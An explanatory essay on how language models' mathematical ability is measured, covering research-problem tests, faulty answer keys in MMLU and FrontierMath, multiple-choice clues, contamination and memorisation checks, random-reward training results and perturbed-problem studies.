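Olympiad problems have short, neat solutions that the people who set them know students can find in a few hours. The First Proof project uses problems that came up in mathematicians' own research and whose solutions are still unpublished. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid and Srivastava, 2026) reports a test of several AI systems on ten such problems. According to Harvard CMSA's *First Proof, Second Batch* (2026), referees who did not know which system wrote each solution rated it as essentially flawless, publishable with minor revisions, in need of major revisions, or rejected.

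The best system solved six or seven of the ten. Howlett (2026) explains in *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* that the number is uncertain because solutions with minor, easily repaired flaws counted as correct, and some solutions were borderline. ChatGPT-5.5 Pro alone solved four or five. The best system used the same model but let it consult others, including Claude and Gemini, when it was stuck. Such systems check the proof outside the model that writes it, so a slip is less likely to survive.

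Reading the solutions was a large part of the work. Mohammed Abouzaid, one of the organisers, told Harvard FAS that a main finding was "how hard it is to check these solutions". It can take an expert many hours to assess a fluent proof with one false step.

First Proof tested five systems on ten new problems in October 2026. Each system had one attempt per problem, and about 30 referees gave separate scores for correctness, exposition (how clear the writing is) and attribution (whether it credits earlier work) (First Proof, *Third Batch Benchmark*, 2026). This time, a wrong solution could earn a negative score, which is worse than giving no answer.

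ProofCouncil, a system that combines several models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, solved nine of the ten problems. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved seven, and every problem was solved by at least one system. First Proof (2026) gives the total cost as $1,888 for ProofCouncil and $36 for GPT-6 Astra, so ProofCouncil solved two more problems at about 50 times the cost. Every solution from a system built on the open-weight model Kimi K3 contained major errors.

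The writing was weaker than the mathematics. The referees found adequate citations in only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions and seven of ProofCouncil's. About a third of ProofCouncil's solutions received a negative average score for exposition. These problems matter in research because other people need to check a proof and know which parts are new, though they aren't errors in the five steps of solving a problem.

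A formal proof in Lean avoids much of this work, because a program checks every step. Writing such proofs was still difficult for models in spring 2026, when GPT-5.5 could do it for only 17% of the 41 recent research results in a MathArena test. On October 6, OpenAI released AI-written results on 372 open problems from most areas of mathematics, and 42% of them came with a complete Lean proof. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that by October 10, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and another 14 had needed repairs. They add that such repairs are normal in research mathematics.

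## Wrong answer keys and the weaknesses of multiple choice

On MMLU, models sometimes lose marks because the answer key is wrong and sometimes gain them because the multiple-choice options give the answer away. Wrong keys are rare in the school mathematics questions but common enough in formal logic and abstract algebra to change what a high score in those subjects means.

### Checking 5,700 questions

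Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024), in *Are We Done with MMLU?*, report what 14 experts found when they checked 100 random questions from each of MMLU's 57 subjects. The experts looked for each question's source online, compared the answer there with MMLU's, and then decided for themselves. The checked set, MMLU-Redux, sorts faults into five types:

- The question is unclear. One econometrics question refers to an "equation 16" that it doesn't include.
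- The options are unclear. In astronomy, 10¹⁶ turned into 1016.
- No option is correct. Some chemistry questions had five options at the source, and the correct one got lost when MMLU cut them to four.
- More than one option is correct.
- The key names a wrong option although a correct one is available.

Gema and colleagues estimate that 6.49% of all MMLU questions are faulty. The estimate weights subjects by size, so nearly a third of it comes from professional law, the largest subject, where 18 questions per 100 are faulty. Virology has the highest rate, at 57 per 100. The table shows the seven quantitative subjects, plus college chemistry and college physics.

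| Subject | Faulty questions per 100 | Most common fault |
|---|---|---|
| College chemistry | 25 | wrong key (21) |
| Formal logic | 13 | more than one correct option (9) |
| Abstract algebra | 9 | wrong key (6) |
| Elementary mathematics | 3 | wrong key (2) |
| Econometrics | 3 | unclear question (3) |
| High-school statistics | 2 | wrong key (2) |
| High-school mathematics | 1 | wrong key (1) |
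| College mathematics | 1 | unclear question (1) |
| College physics | 0 | |

At these rates, about 48 of the 1,304 questions in the seven quantitative subjects are faulty, or 3.7%. More than half of these are in formal logic and abstract algebra, which together have 17% of the questions.

Some of the errors in MMLU's abstract algebra questions come from a change in terminology. A ring is a system with addition and multiplication, and modern textbooks usually require it to contain a 1. Some of MMLU's answers are based on a looser definition without that requirement. The even numbers, for example, are a ring only under the looser definition.

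In one formal logic question, the answer key marks (*F* ∧ *L*) ∧ ¬*C* as correct and *F* ∧ *L* ∧ ¬*C* as wrong. Here ∧ means "and", and ¬ means "not". Both formulas are true only when *F* and *L* are true and *C* is false, so the brackets make no difference, just as they make none in (2 + 3) + 4. Gema and colleagues could not find out why the key rejects the second formula. Some logic courses require brackets around every pair, so it may break a notation rule that students of the original course knew but that a model can't infer from the question alone.

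### What a faulty key does to a score

Suppose a solver reasons perfectly through 100 formal logic questions with this mix of faults. It gets the 87 sound questions right. On the nine with more than one correct option, it has to guess which one the key accepts, so it gets four or five of them if there are usually two correct options. It loses most of the other four. Its score is about 92%, so a model with that score may have no weakness in formal logic. In high-school mathematics, a model that scores 92% has failed on at least seven sound questions in every 100.

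Wrong answer keys lower a weak model's score much less than a strong model's. GPT-3's score of 29% in formal logic suggests that it could answer about 5% of the questions and guessed the rest. A blind guess matches a wrong key as often as a right one, so the faulty questions probably lowered GPT-3's score by less than one percentage point. They hardly explain why the first models did so badly.

In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) rechecked all 270 high-school mathematics questions in MMLU and checked samples from 14 other benchmarks. They gave every question to several leading models and read the questions that at least one model got wrong. This method can miss a bad question if all the models agree with its key. They found two bad questions among the 270. One refers to a curve "given parametrically by the equations" but never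 gives the equations. They also found that one of the MMLU-Redux experts had changed a correct high-school answer to an incorrect one, so the single fault in the table is probably a mistake in the audit.

On the 268 sound questions in MMLU's high-school mathematics set, OpenAI's o1 made one error at its highest setting, DeepSeek-R1 made two, and Mistral Small made 62. Across 24 models, bad questions caused only 5% of the errors on the original set, so a low score there almost entirely reflects real mistakes. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, bad questions caused 48% of the errors.

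Cleaning a benchmark can also uncover model weaknesses that looked like noise. One problem asks how many six-seat buses a school needs for 4,422 students. The June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly divided to get 737, then rounded up to 738 because there can't be a fraction of a bus, even though 737 is already a whole number. When Vendrow and colleagues wrote more problems of this kind with prime numbers as answers, the model made the same mistake 20% of the time.

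Gema and colleagues argue that the faults also change how models rank, but their evidence for this is weaker. When they counted only the sound questions in virology, Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model went from 16th to first. But it was 16th among all the models on Stanford's HELM leaderboard, and it tied for first with three others in a group of only ten. Only 43 of the virology questions were sound, and the best of the ten models answered just three more of them correctly than the worst.

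In college chemistry, some of the paired scores can't come from the same set of answers. GPT-4 Turbo's 53% on all 100 questions means 53 right answers, but its 76% on the 75 sound questions means 57. The two columns presumably come from different test runs, and differences between runs could by themselves change the models' order.

### Matching a faulty key

If a model's answer matches a wrong answer key, the model may have seen the key. Gema and colleagues compared models' scores on faulty and sound questions in seven subjects with many faulty questions. The models usually did worse on the faulty ones, as one would expect. But in professional law and formal logic they sometimes did equally well or better, which Gema and colleagues suggest may be a sign of memorisation.

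At least part of this has a simpler explanation. Professional law and formal logic are the only two of the seven subjects in which most faulty questions have more than one correct option (11 of 18 in law and 9 of 13 in logic). A model that reasons well can match the key on such a question without having seen it. It would do so about half the time if it picked at random between two correct options, and more often if it tended to choose the conventional form, such as the formula with all its brackets. In college chemistry, where 21 of the 25 faulty questions have wrong keys, a model that reasons well should do badly on them, and the models generally did.

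The samples are also small. With 13 faulty formal logic questions, a score of around 50% has a standard error of 14 points, so "equally well" could easily be chance. The law and logic results are therefore poor evidence of memorisation, though it remains possible.

Models also match answer keys on GSM8K that they arguably shouldn't. Vendrow and colleagues found faults in 27 of 300 problems, but the average model lost only about five marks on those 27. In one of them, ten stalls have 20 cows each, and a farmer divides 40 new cows equally among "the twenty stalls". The question is how many cows are in eight of the stalls. With twenty stalls the answer is 8 × 22 = 176, and with ten it is 8 × 24 = 192. A model can match the key by interpreting the inconsistency as the problem's author did, but it could also have memorised the answer.

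A more direct test removes everything a model could reason from. Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024), in *Artifacts or Abduction*, gave models questions in which all four options were the correct answer, so only a model that remembered the letter could do better than guessing. They also tried blank options and no options at all. Across four open models and three benchmarks, including MMLU, models given these prompts did better than always choosing the most common letter only once, and barely. The four models date from 2023, so the result is weak evidence about later ones. The test would also miss a model that remembered the text of an answer but not its letter.

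### Answering without the question

Balepur and colleagues designed those prompts to explain why, in 11 of 12 combinations of model and benchmark, the same models did significantly better than the most-common-letter strategy when shown only the options, without the question.

The models seem to have compared the options. When Balepur and colleagues gave them one option at a time and asked whether it was correct, the models usually did worse on MMLU than when they were given all four. If three options are odd numbers and one is even, for example, a model might pick the even one because it stands out.

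A model can sometimes also infer the question from the answer options. In one science item from another benchmark, the options were a glass bottle, a metal can, a plastic bottle and an apple core. A model guessed that the question was which is most likely to be biodegradable, and the real question was which will decay fastest. In a sample of 43 cases in which Llama 2 had picked the correct option and guessed a question that the options could answer, the guess had the same meaning as the original 42% of the time. This is quite an impressive kind of reasoning, but it isn't what the benchmark was supposed to measure.

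In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) tested how well a model can score using only such clues. They trained a small Qwen model to pick the correct answer from the options alone, and it scored 39% on MMLU, more than the 34.5% that crowd workers had scored with the questions in front of them. The training makes the comparison unfair to the crowd workers, and a model that sees the question may not use these clues at all. But a model can get at least some of the marks on MMLU without seeing the questions.

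In mathematics, options also let a test-taker check answers instead of working them out. Suppose a question asks for the largest solution of *x*³ − 4*x*² + *x* + 6 = 0 and offers 3, 4, 5 and 6. Putting in 3 gives 27 − 36 + 3 + 6 = 0, and the other three options don't give zero, so a test-taker can choose 3 without factoring the equation. Options can also alert a solver to a mistake, as in MMLU's question about the blinking lights. Chandak and colleagues saw that models typically solved the problem first and, if their answer wasn't among the options, tried again or went through the options one by one.

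### Shuffling the options

If a model can answer a question, the order of the options shouldn't affect its answer. Balepur and colleagues cite several studies that together found scores can change substantially when testers reorder the options, replace the letters with other symbols or change the solved examples in the prompt.

Shuffling the answer choices helps detect a model that prefers a particular letter. Such a preference may explain the small Gopher model's suspiciously good score in high-school statistics. If a tester asks each question four times and moves the correct answer from A to B to C to D, a model that always picks the same letter will score exactly 25%. If the tester gives a mark only when the model is right all four times, that model will score zero, and one that guesses independently each time will succeed on about one question in 256.

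### Scoring free answers

Shuffling the options doesn't remove the clues they contain. Chandak and colleagues recommend removing the options and using a method they call answer matching. The model answers in its own words, and a second language model, which is given the correct answer, checks whether the two answers mean the same thing.

Chandak and colleagues tried this on level-5 MATH problems, which also have a multiple-choice version. A Qwen model with 7 billion parameters answered the problems, and the rule-based program Math Verify determined which of its free-form answers were correct. The researchers then used a statistic called Scott's π to measure how well other scoring methods agreed with Math Verify. Scott's π is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

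| Way of scoring | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Multiple choice, options shown together | 0.26 |
| Multiple choice, each option judged separately | 0.43 |
| Most probable option, with no options in the prompt | 0.07 |
| DeepSeek-V3 as judge, without the correct answer | 0.72 |
| Qwen3 with 1.7 billion parameters, matching against the correct answer | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek-V3, matching against the correct answer | 0.98 |

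When the model had to write its own answers, it solved about half of the problems, so chance alone would produce agreement on roughly half. A π of 0.26 therefore means that multiple-choice grading was correct on only about two problems in three, compared with 98 or 99 in 100 for answer matching. In 85% of the disagreements, the model picked the correct option but couldn't produce the answer without the options.

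Two tests can give a model nearly the same score without measuring the same thing. Judging each option separately gave an overall score of about 50%, close to the true 52%. But agreement on individual problems was only 0.43, so the model often passed a problem on one test and failed it on the other.

Answer matching works best where a question has a single correct answer, as most mathematics questions do. Many MMLU-style questions make no sense without their options ("Which of the following statements is true?"). When Chandak and colleagues filtered two other multiple-choice tests for questions that could stand alone, they had to drop more than half, and the rest were skewed towards science and mathematics. On the remaining questions of GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, removing the options lowered scores by more than 20%. The best models scored 60%, and the ranking of the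 models changed. Chandak and colleagues did not test whether a model could get undeserved credit by answering vaguely or giving several answers at once.

### Ten options and harder questions

A different remedy is to keep multiple choice and make it harder. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *MMLU-Pro*, describe a test of 12,032 questions that they built from MMLU in four stages:

1. They gave MMLU to eight small models and removed the 5,886 questions that more than four of them got right. Business lost 60% of its questions this way, and mathematics only 16%.
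2. They added harder science and mathematics questions from a study website and two existing collections.
3. GPT-4 Turbo wrote extra wrong options, to bring each question to ten.
4. Experts checked the questions and the key, and removed extra options that turned out to be correct. This left 17% of the questions with fewer than ten.

The table shows how five models did on both tests, with and without a chain of thought.

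| Model | MMLU, direct | MMLU, chain of thought | MMLU-Pro, direct | MMLU-Pro, chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.2% | 88.7% | 53.5% | 72.6% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.7% | 86.5% | 48.4% | 63.7% |
| Phi-3-medium | 78.0% | 79.4% | 47.5% | 55.7% |
| Llama 3 (8 billion) | 66.6% | 62.7% | 31.5% | 35.4% |
| Gemma (7 billion) | 66.0% | 62.4% | 27.0% | 33.7% |

With a chain of thought, GPT-4o lost 16 points and Gemma lost 29. Part of the drop comes from guessing, which succeeds one time in ten instead of one in four. If both models had known the same share of the MMLU-Pro answers but guessed the rest from four options, GPT-4o would have scored about 77% and Gemma about 45%. Fewer lucky guesses therefore account for roughly 5 of GPT-4o's 16 points and 11 of Gemma's 29, and the harder questions account for the rest.

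A chain of thought made little difference on MMLU, and it lowered the scores of the two weakest models. On MMLU-Pro it raised the scores of all five models, by 4 to 19 points. Wang and colleagues conclude that their questions need more reasoning, which is plausible because many of the new ones involve long calculations. But they changed the questions and the number of options at the same time, so the table can't show how much each change contributed to the difference. GPT-4o scored 76.1% on MMLU-Pro's mathematics questions, which was higher than its overall score and much higher than its 51.0% in law. With written working, mathematics had gone from one of language models' worst subjects to one of their better ones.

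MMLU-Pro also separated models more clearly for a while. GPT-4o led GPT-4 Turbo by 9 points on MMLU-Pro, compared with one or two on MMLU. When Wang and colleagues tried 24 reasonable ways of wording the prompt, MMLU-Pro scores typically varied by about 2 points, compared with 4 to 5 on MMLU.

MMLU-Pro's extra options lower the score from blind guessing but seem to make the correct answer easier to spot. Without seeing the questions, Chandak and colleagues' classifier scored 41% on MMLU-Pro, where guessing gets about 10%. Corrected for guessing, its score was 34%, compared with 19% on MMLU. Options written by a language model probably differ in style from those written by people who set exams, and a trained classifier can detect the difference. The same Qwen model scored only 23% without such training.

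### Errors in harder tests

MMLU-Pro's filter keeps most of the faulty questions, because it removes questions that small models get right, and small models will usually fail to match a wrong key. If about 6.5% of MMLU's questions are faulty and the filter keeps nearly all of them while removing 42% of the test, the faulty share rises to around 11%. Experts who checked the 8,051 remaining questions found 350 wrong answers and 385 bad questions, about 9% in total, which is close to that estimate. They caught many of the errors, but Gema and colleagues report that others are still in MMLU-Pro. In a sample of 120 of GPT-4o's mistakes on the final test, reviewers attributed only 2% to the answer key, so the remaining errors didn't matter much at the time, but they matter more as models approach the maximum score.

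Writing new problems doesn't solve this either. FrontierMath is a set of original problems that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted for the research group Epoch AI. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours, and some take days. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced on its page *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. A month later, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) put the share with errors at 42%. Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, which left 338. Tier 4, the hardest group, was no worse, with errors in 19 of 50 problems.

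That is more than six times the rate estimated for MMLU, whose questions students had copied from the web. The rate is probably higher partly because few people can check a research-level answer. Wrong keys are also hard to notice when models fail most of the problems. If all of these errors affected the final answer, a perfect solver would have scored only 58% on the original version, and people would have underestimated its ability.

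Models are now good enough to help find such errors, which they weren't in 2024. Gema and colleagues asked leading models of that year to pick out MMLU's faulty questions. Claude 3 Opus, given passages from a web search collection, found the largest share, 84%, but most of the questions it flagged were fine. On FrontierMath, Epoch AI believed most of the models' flags were correct even before people had checked them. The final count of errors was higher than the number of flags, though it may include milder errors.

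## Memorised problems, altered problems and new ones

Errors in an answer key usually lower a strong model's score, but memorising the key can raise a model's score on problems it couldn't solve. Most of the questions in MMLU and MATH were online before the benchmarks were compiled, so a model's pretraining data may include them and their solutions. Some researchers look for direct signs of memorisation, such as a model completing a question from its first few words. These signs are strong in some models and absent in others. Other researchers alter a problem so that a memorised answer is no longer correct. Those results are harder to interpret, because a score can also drop by chance or because the new version is more difficult.

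### How test questions get into training text

Contamination can happen without anyone cheating, because web crawls collect exam questions along with everything else. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) mentions GitHub, a code-sharing site where people store benchmark problems with their official solutions. *Functional Benchmarks for Robust Evaluation of Reasoning Performance, and the Reasoning Gap* (Srivastava, M B and colleagues, 2024) lists indirect routes, namely paraphrased questions, training text from another model that had been exposed to the test, and new models built on older ones whose training data is hard to trace.

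The harm from leaked test questions depends on whether the answers leak too. *An Open Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* (2023) shows one MMLU question that appears almost word for word, with its answer, in the training text of Meta's Llama models. Another question appears on a page without its options or answer. If the answer appears nowhere else in the training text, a model would still have to work it out.

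Developers often search their training text for test questions. *Investigating Data Contamination in Modern Benchmarks for Large Language Models* (Deng, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) reports that GPT-3's developers looked for runs of 13 words that appeared in both the test questions and the training data, and that PaLM's developers counted a question as contaminated if 70% of its eight-word runs also appeared in the training data. Such searches can miss a reworded question, and outsiders can't run them on a model whose training text is secret.

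The 13.8% contamination rate for MMLU comes from a sample of 513 questions. That is enough for a rough overall figure, with a standard error of about 1.5 points, but it averages only nine questions per subject. The highest rate, 66.7% in philosophy, probably means six questions out of nine. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* estimates that contamination raised accuracy by 3 to 5 points, depending on the group of subjects. If that is right, contamination explains only a small part of the rise in MMLU scores since 2020.

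### Predictable questions and deleted options

Hendrycks and colleagues checked whether GPT-3 had memorised MMLU. A model that has memorised a question should assign its text a high probability and tend to answer it correctly. They compared the average probability GPT-3 assigned to the questions in each subject with its accuracy in that subject. The correlation was −0.43 without solved examples in the prompt and −0.56 with them. GPT-3 tended to do worse in subjects where it assigned the questions a higher probability, and they took this as a sign that it had not memorised the exact questions.

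The check was too coarse to rule out much. Suppose GPT-3 had memorised five of a subject's 100 questions and would otherwise have got 44% of those five right. Memorisation would then add about three points to its score, which would go unnoticed when scores ranged from 26% to 69% across subjects. Subjects also differ in vocabulary and style, which affects how predictable their questions are, so comparing questions within a subject would have been a better test. The researchers also argued that most questions came from PDFs or websites that keep the answers on a separate page. This makes it less likely that a model learned question and answer together, but both pages could still be in its training data.

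Deng and colleagues used a more direct method. They deleted one wrong option from an MMLU question and asked the model to supply it, given the question, the correct answer and the other two wrong options. Many wrong options are possible, so a model that writes exactly the missing one has probably seen the question before. One question was which of four options is not a nonstate actor that threatens the United States. The answer is China, and ChatGPT supplied the deleted option, "Drug traffickers".

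GPT-4 reproduced the missing option exactly in 57% of cases and ChatGPT in 52%, compared with 1% for Mistral 7B and 0% for the 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2. To see what full contamination would look like, Deng and colleagues fine-tuned ChatGPT on the MMLU test set, and its success rate rose to nearly 100%.

These results provide little evidence about mathematics, because Deng and colleagues first removed questions whose options contained mathematical symbols or were too similar to each other. A model could have inferred a missing option in those questions from the pattern of the rest. Low rates are also ambiguous, because a model can fail this test by misunderstanding the instructions. Several other open models that the researchers tried kept giving the correct answer instead of inventing a wrong one.

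The 2026 audit repeated the method on six newer models and flagged 72.5% of cases on average, but it counted partial matches. DeepSeek-R1 partly reconstructed 76.6% of the missing options and reproduced none exactly. A partial match is much weaker evidence of memorisation than an exact one, because the options for one question often share words.

### Completing half a problem

The clearest evidence that models have memorised MATH problems comes from a test in which Wu and colleagues gave them the beginning of each problem in MATH-500 and let them continue. One prompt was "For how many positive integers *n* > 1 is". Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B continued with "it true that 2²⁴ is a perfect *n*th power?", which is exactly how the problem ends, and then gave the correct answer, 7. Llama 3.1 generated a different problem about divisors.

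The table shows how often three models reproduced the rest of a problem exactly when they saw the first 60% of it.

| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 (8 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 21.2% | 3.8% |
| AMC (83 problems) | 42.2% | 33.7% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 version | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The last two tests are newer than the Qwen2.5 models, so the models could not have been trained on them. They serve as a control, because if Qwen were just good at predicting how mathematics problems end, it should have completed some of these problems too.

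The control matters because problems can have standard endings that a model can guess. Given the first 80% of the text, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed five of the 30 problems on the 2025 AIME exactly, and Llama completed three. Completing a problem from that point is therefore weak evidence of memorisation. Given only the first 40%, Qwen2.5-Math-7B still completed 39.2% of the MATH-500 problems but none of the 2025 AIME problems.

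The same model also answered 53.6% of the MATH-500 problems correctly when given only the first 60% of each problem's text, and 41.2% when given only the first 40%. Llama answered 2.4% correctly when given the first 60%. A model can occasionally guess the answer to a problem it hasn't fully seen, but it can't guess the answers to half of them. Wu and colleagues found similar signs of memorisation in the later Qwen3 models.

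Qwen2.5-Math-7B might be able to solve many of these problems even if it had never seen them, but MATH-500 can't show how many.

### Rewards from a coin toss

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, found another odd result with the same model. They trained it by reinforcement learning on a separate set of mathematics problems, but changed what earned a reward. Before this training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500.

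| What the training rewarded | Gain on MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| The correct final answer | 29.1 points |
| The most common answer among 64 of the model's own earlier solutions | 27.1 points |
| A specific wrong answer that the model often gave | 24.1 points |
| Nothing in particular (a coin toss) | 21.4 points |
| Any answer in a box | 13.8 points |

Rewards assigned by coin toss, which contain no information about mathematics, produced almost three-quarters of the gain from correct rewards. Results for other model families were mostly as expected. Meta's Llama 3 models and OLMo 2, an open model with public training data, improved little or got worse with random rewards.

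Random rewards can have an effect because the training algorithm limits how much a model can change at once. In simplified form, it compares a token's new probability with its old one and allows changes of up to 20% either way. Beyond that limit, it ignores updates that would move the probability further from its old value and keeps those that would move it back.

- A token with an old probability of 50% has a permitted range of 40% to 60%. Random updates can leave this range at either end, so the corrections cancel out on average.
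- A token with an old probability of 85% has a permitted range of 68% to 102%. No probability can exceed 100%, so updates can only leave the range at the bottom, and every correction is upwards.

Random rewards therefore tend to strengthen whatever the model was already likely to write. Researchers disagree about what that was in Qwen's case.

Shao and colleagues suggest a useful habit. Qwen2.5-Math-7B often writes Python code in its solutions, although it can't run it. Before the training, 65% of its MATH-500 solutions contained code, and these were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the others. Afterwards, more than 90% contained code. This explanation seems incomplete. If both accuracies had stayed the same, a rise to 90% would have brought the score to

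0.9 × 60.9% + 0.1 × 28.0% ≈ 57.6%,

a gain of 8 points instead of 21.

Wu and colleagues think that the training mainly brought out memorised answers. To test this, they generated arithmetic problems that no model could have seen, such as

45² − (94/6) / ((76/4) / (19/5) − 35³) + 81²,

which equals about 8586.0004. With correct rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved steadily and eventually beat the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model. With random rewards, training was unstable and brought little or no gain. When the researchers rewarded wrong answers instead of right ones, performance collapsed.

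This is good evidence that random rewards don't teach arithmetic, but it doesn't settle why they helped on MATH-500. Long sums of this kind are new, but they also differ from competition problems in other ways. Wu and colleagues also gave partial credit for close answers, because the model almost never matched every decimal place. An answer of 8,500 to the problem above would earn about half a point, while a close but wrong answer in Shao and colleagues' training earned nothing.

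Part of the gain may also come from an unfairly low starting score. Wu and colleagues found that the standard chat format, which adds conversation markers around a question, greatly lowered the untrained Qwen model's score. Much of the apparent improvement only restored what the model could do without that format. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu similarly argue that a model trained to reason better should at least beat the original model given a few solved examples in its prompt, which require no training.

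Other researchers doubt both main explanations. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) concludes that random rewards mostly change how varied a model's choices are. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) reports that results with OLMo 2 depended on how far pretraining had progressed and on the input. The researchers trained one version of the model on strings of random tokens. Adding an instruction to solve a mathematics problem changed the outcome sharply, although there was no problem to solve. Gupta and Joshi consider the question open.

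Random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on the 2024 AIME by 10.2 points, or about three problems. On the newer problems of the 2025 AIME, the rewards other than the one for correct answers changed its score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points. Thirty problems are too few for a firm conclusion, but the pattern fits memorisation better than a general improvement. In a revised version of their paper, Shao and colleagues warn that large gains on Qwen models may not reflect real improvements in ability.

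### One problem, altered twice

*MATH-Perturb* (2025) distinguishes simple alterations, which leave the solution method intact, from hard ones, which look similar but make the method fail. A MATH problem that Srivastava and colleagues discuss can illustrate the difference. The task is to find the probability that the two E's are not next to each other when the letters of SIXTEEN are arranged at random.

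There are 7!/2 = 2,520 different arrangements. To count those with the E's together, the solver treats EE as a single letter, which leaves six letters and 6! = 720 arrangements. The probability that the E's are together is 720/2,520 = 2/7, so the answer is 5/7.

A simple way to alter the problem is to replace SIXTEEN with FREEZING, which has eight letters and also two E's. The method stays the same, but the answer changes from 5/7 to 3/4. A model that has memorised only the answer 5/7 will fail, but one that has learned the method will solve the altered problem, whether or not it understands the method.

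A hard alteration uses ELEMENT, which has three E's, and asks how likely it is that no two of them are next to each other. Treating EEE as one letter now gives the wrong answer. All three E's are together with probability 120/840 = 1/7, and subtracting this from 1 gives 6/7, but that includes arrangements with two E's together and the third elsewhere. A solver can instead arrange L, M, N and T first, in 24 ways, and then put the E's into three of the five gaps between and around them, in 10 ways. The probability is 240/840 = 2/7.

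A model that gets SIXTEEN and FREEZING right but ELEMENT wrong may be applying a learned method without checking that it fits. ELEMENT is also harder, though, and many students who understand the original would get it wrong. The score alone isn't enough to distinguish these explanations, but the wrong answers can help. A model that answers 5/7 for FREEZING has probably remembered the original answer, and one that answers 6/7 for ELEMENT has applied the old method where it doesn't work.

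*MATH-Perturb* makes both simple and hard alterations to level-5 MATH problems. *Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness* (2025) notes that the original method no longer works on the hard versions, which are also somewhat more difficult. A drop in accuracy on the simple versions is therefore better evidence of memorised answers than a drop on the hard versions.

### Altered versions of MATH and MMLU

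In 2022, Lewkowycz and colleagues altered 20 MATH problems that the middle-sized Minerva model had answered correctly by majority vote. They changed the wording or the numbers and compared how many of the model's sampled solutions were right before and after. Roughly the same problems were easy or hard for the model in both versions, with no clear advantage for the originals. The way the problems were selected makes this result more convincing, because the model had presumably answered some of them correctly by luck, which would tend to make the altered versions look worse.

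Minerva's developers also searched the mathematical web pages in its training data for copies of MATH problems. They took the 100 correctly answered problems on which the model's solutions agreed most and read the 250 passages that most resembled them. None contained the same problem. They also discarded solutions that resembled the official ones and counted the votes again, and the score did not fall much. Twenty altered problems are still a small sample, and the search did not cover the general text on which Google had trained the underlying PaLM model.

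Srivastava and colleagues reached a much gloomier conclusion two years later. They rewrote 2,060 of the 5,000 MATH test problems as computer programs that produce new versions. For the SIXTEEN problem, the program makes up a string of 6 to 16 letters with two E's and calculates the answer. A problem counted as solved only if the model answered the original and three new versions correctly. GPT-4 answered 1,299 of the originals correctly, or 26.0% of the full test, but solved only 541 problems, or 10.8%. The researchers call this relative drop of 58% the "reasoning gap". It was the smallest gap among the models they compared, and the largest was 80%.

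This measure produces a gap for any unreliable model, even one that has memorised nothing. Suppose a model has a 70% chance of solving each version of every problem, independently. It will solve 70% of the originals but only 0.7⁴ = 24% of the problems in all four versions, which gives a gap of 66%. Unreliability can't be the main explanation here, though, because a single new version would then give a gap of only 30% in this example, well short of the final 66%. Srivastava and colleagues found that one new version already produced a gap close to the final one, so GPT-4 mostly solved either all the new versions of a problem or none of them.

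Some new versions are much harder, which better explains part of the drop. One original problem describes two spinners with single-digit labels and asks for the probability that the product of two spins is an even two-digit number. GPT-4 gave the right answer, 7/20, but answered "NO SOLUTION" to all three new versions. The published program for this problem can use labels with up to five digits and ask for a ten-digit product. It can also add up to five extra labels to the first spinner, while the text still describes it as having four sections. A model can fail on such a version without having memorised the original.

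The models also answered without a chain of thought, and GPT-4's 26% is far below what models of its generation scored when they wrote out their steps. Srivastava and colleagues expected the gap to shrink with better prompts. So the 58% gap is not an estimate of how much GPT-4 had memorised, though some of it was probably due to memorisation, since models even matched a faulty answer key and stopped matching when the researchers corrected the problem.

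The 2026 audit reworded 100 MMLU questions to refer to their subject indirectly, and six models lost 7.0 points on average. The losses were largest in law and ethics, at 19.8 points each. The 100 questions were spread across six subjects, so the law and ethics figures are each based on fewer than about 20 questions. Indirect questions can also be harder to understand.

Replacing the questions altogether raises the same problem. *MMLU-CF* (2024) introduced a new test in the style of MMLU, designed to avoid contamination. GPT-4o scored 73.4% on it, compared with 88.0% on MMLU. The gap of almost 15 points is an upper limit on what GPT-4o gained from memorised questions only if the new test is at least as hard. If it is harder, as its designers suggest, memorisation explains less than the whole gap.

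### Imitation or reasoning?

*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024), a study of simpler problems, started the best-known dispute about what these drops mean. The researchers turned 100 school word problems from GSM8K into templates with changeable names and numbers, then generated 50 versions of each to make 50 tests of 100 problems. They tested 25 models, which wrote out their working, unlike those in Srivastava and colleagues' study.

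For 21 of the 25 models, the score on the original problems was higher than the centre of the scores on the new versions, often by more than one standard deviation. Changing only the names had a smaller effect than changing the numbers. Scores also fell as the problems got longer, and by as much as 65% when a problem included an added statement that seemed relevant but wasn't. In the earlier example about a cafeteria's apples, such a statement might be that four of the new apples are green, and a model might wrongly subtract 4.

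Mirzadeh and colleagues define logical reasoning as taking logical steps towards a new goal. They hypothesise that models instead "attempt to replicate the reasoning steps observed in their training data". On this view, a model does more than recall answers, but its success depends on having seen a similar solution. That would explain why adding a sentence that doesn't change the mathematics can lead a model to the wrong answer.

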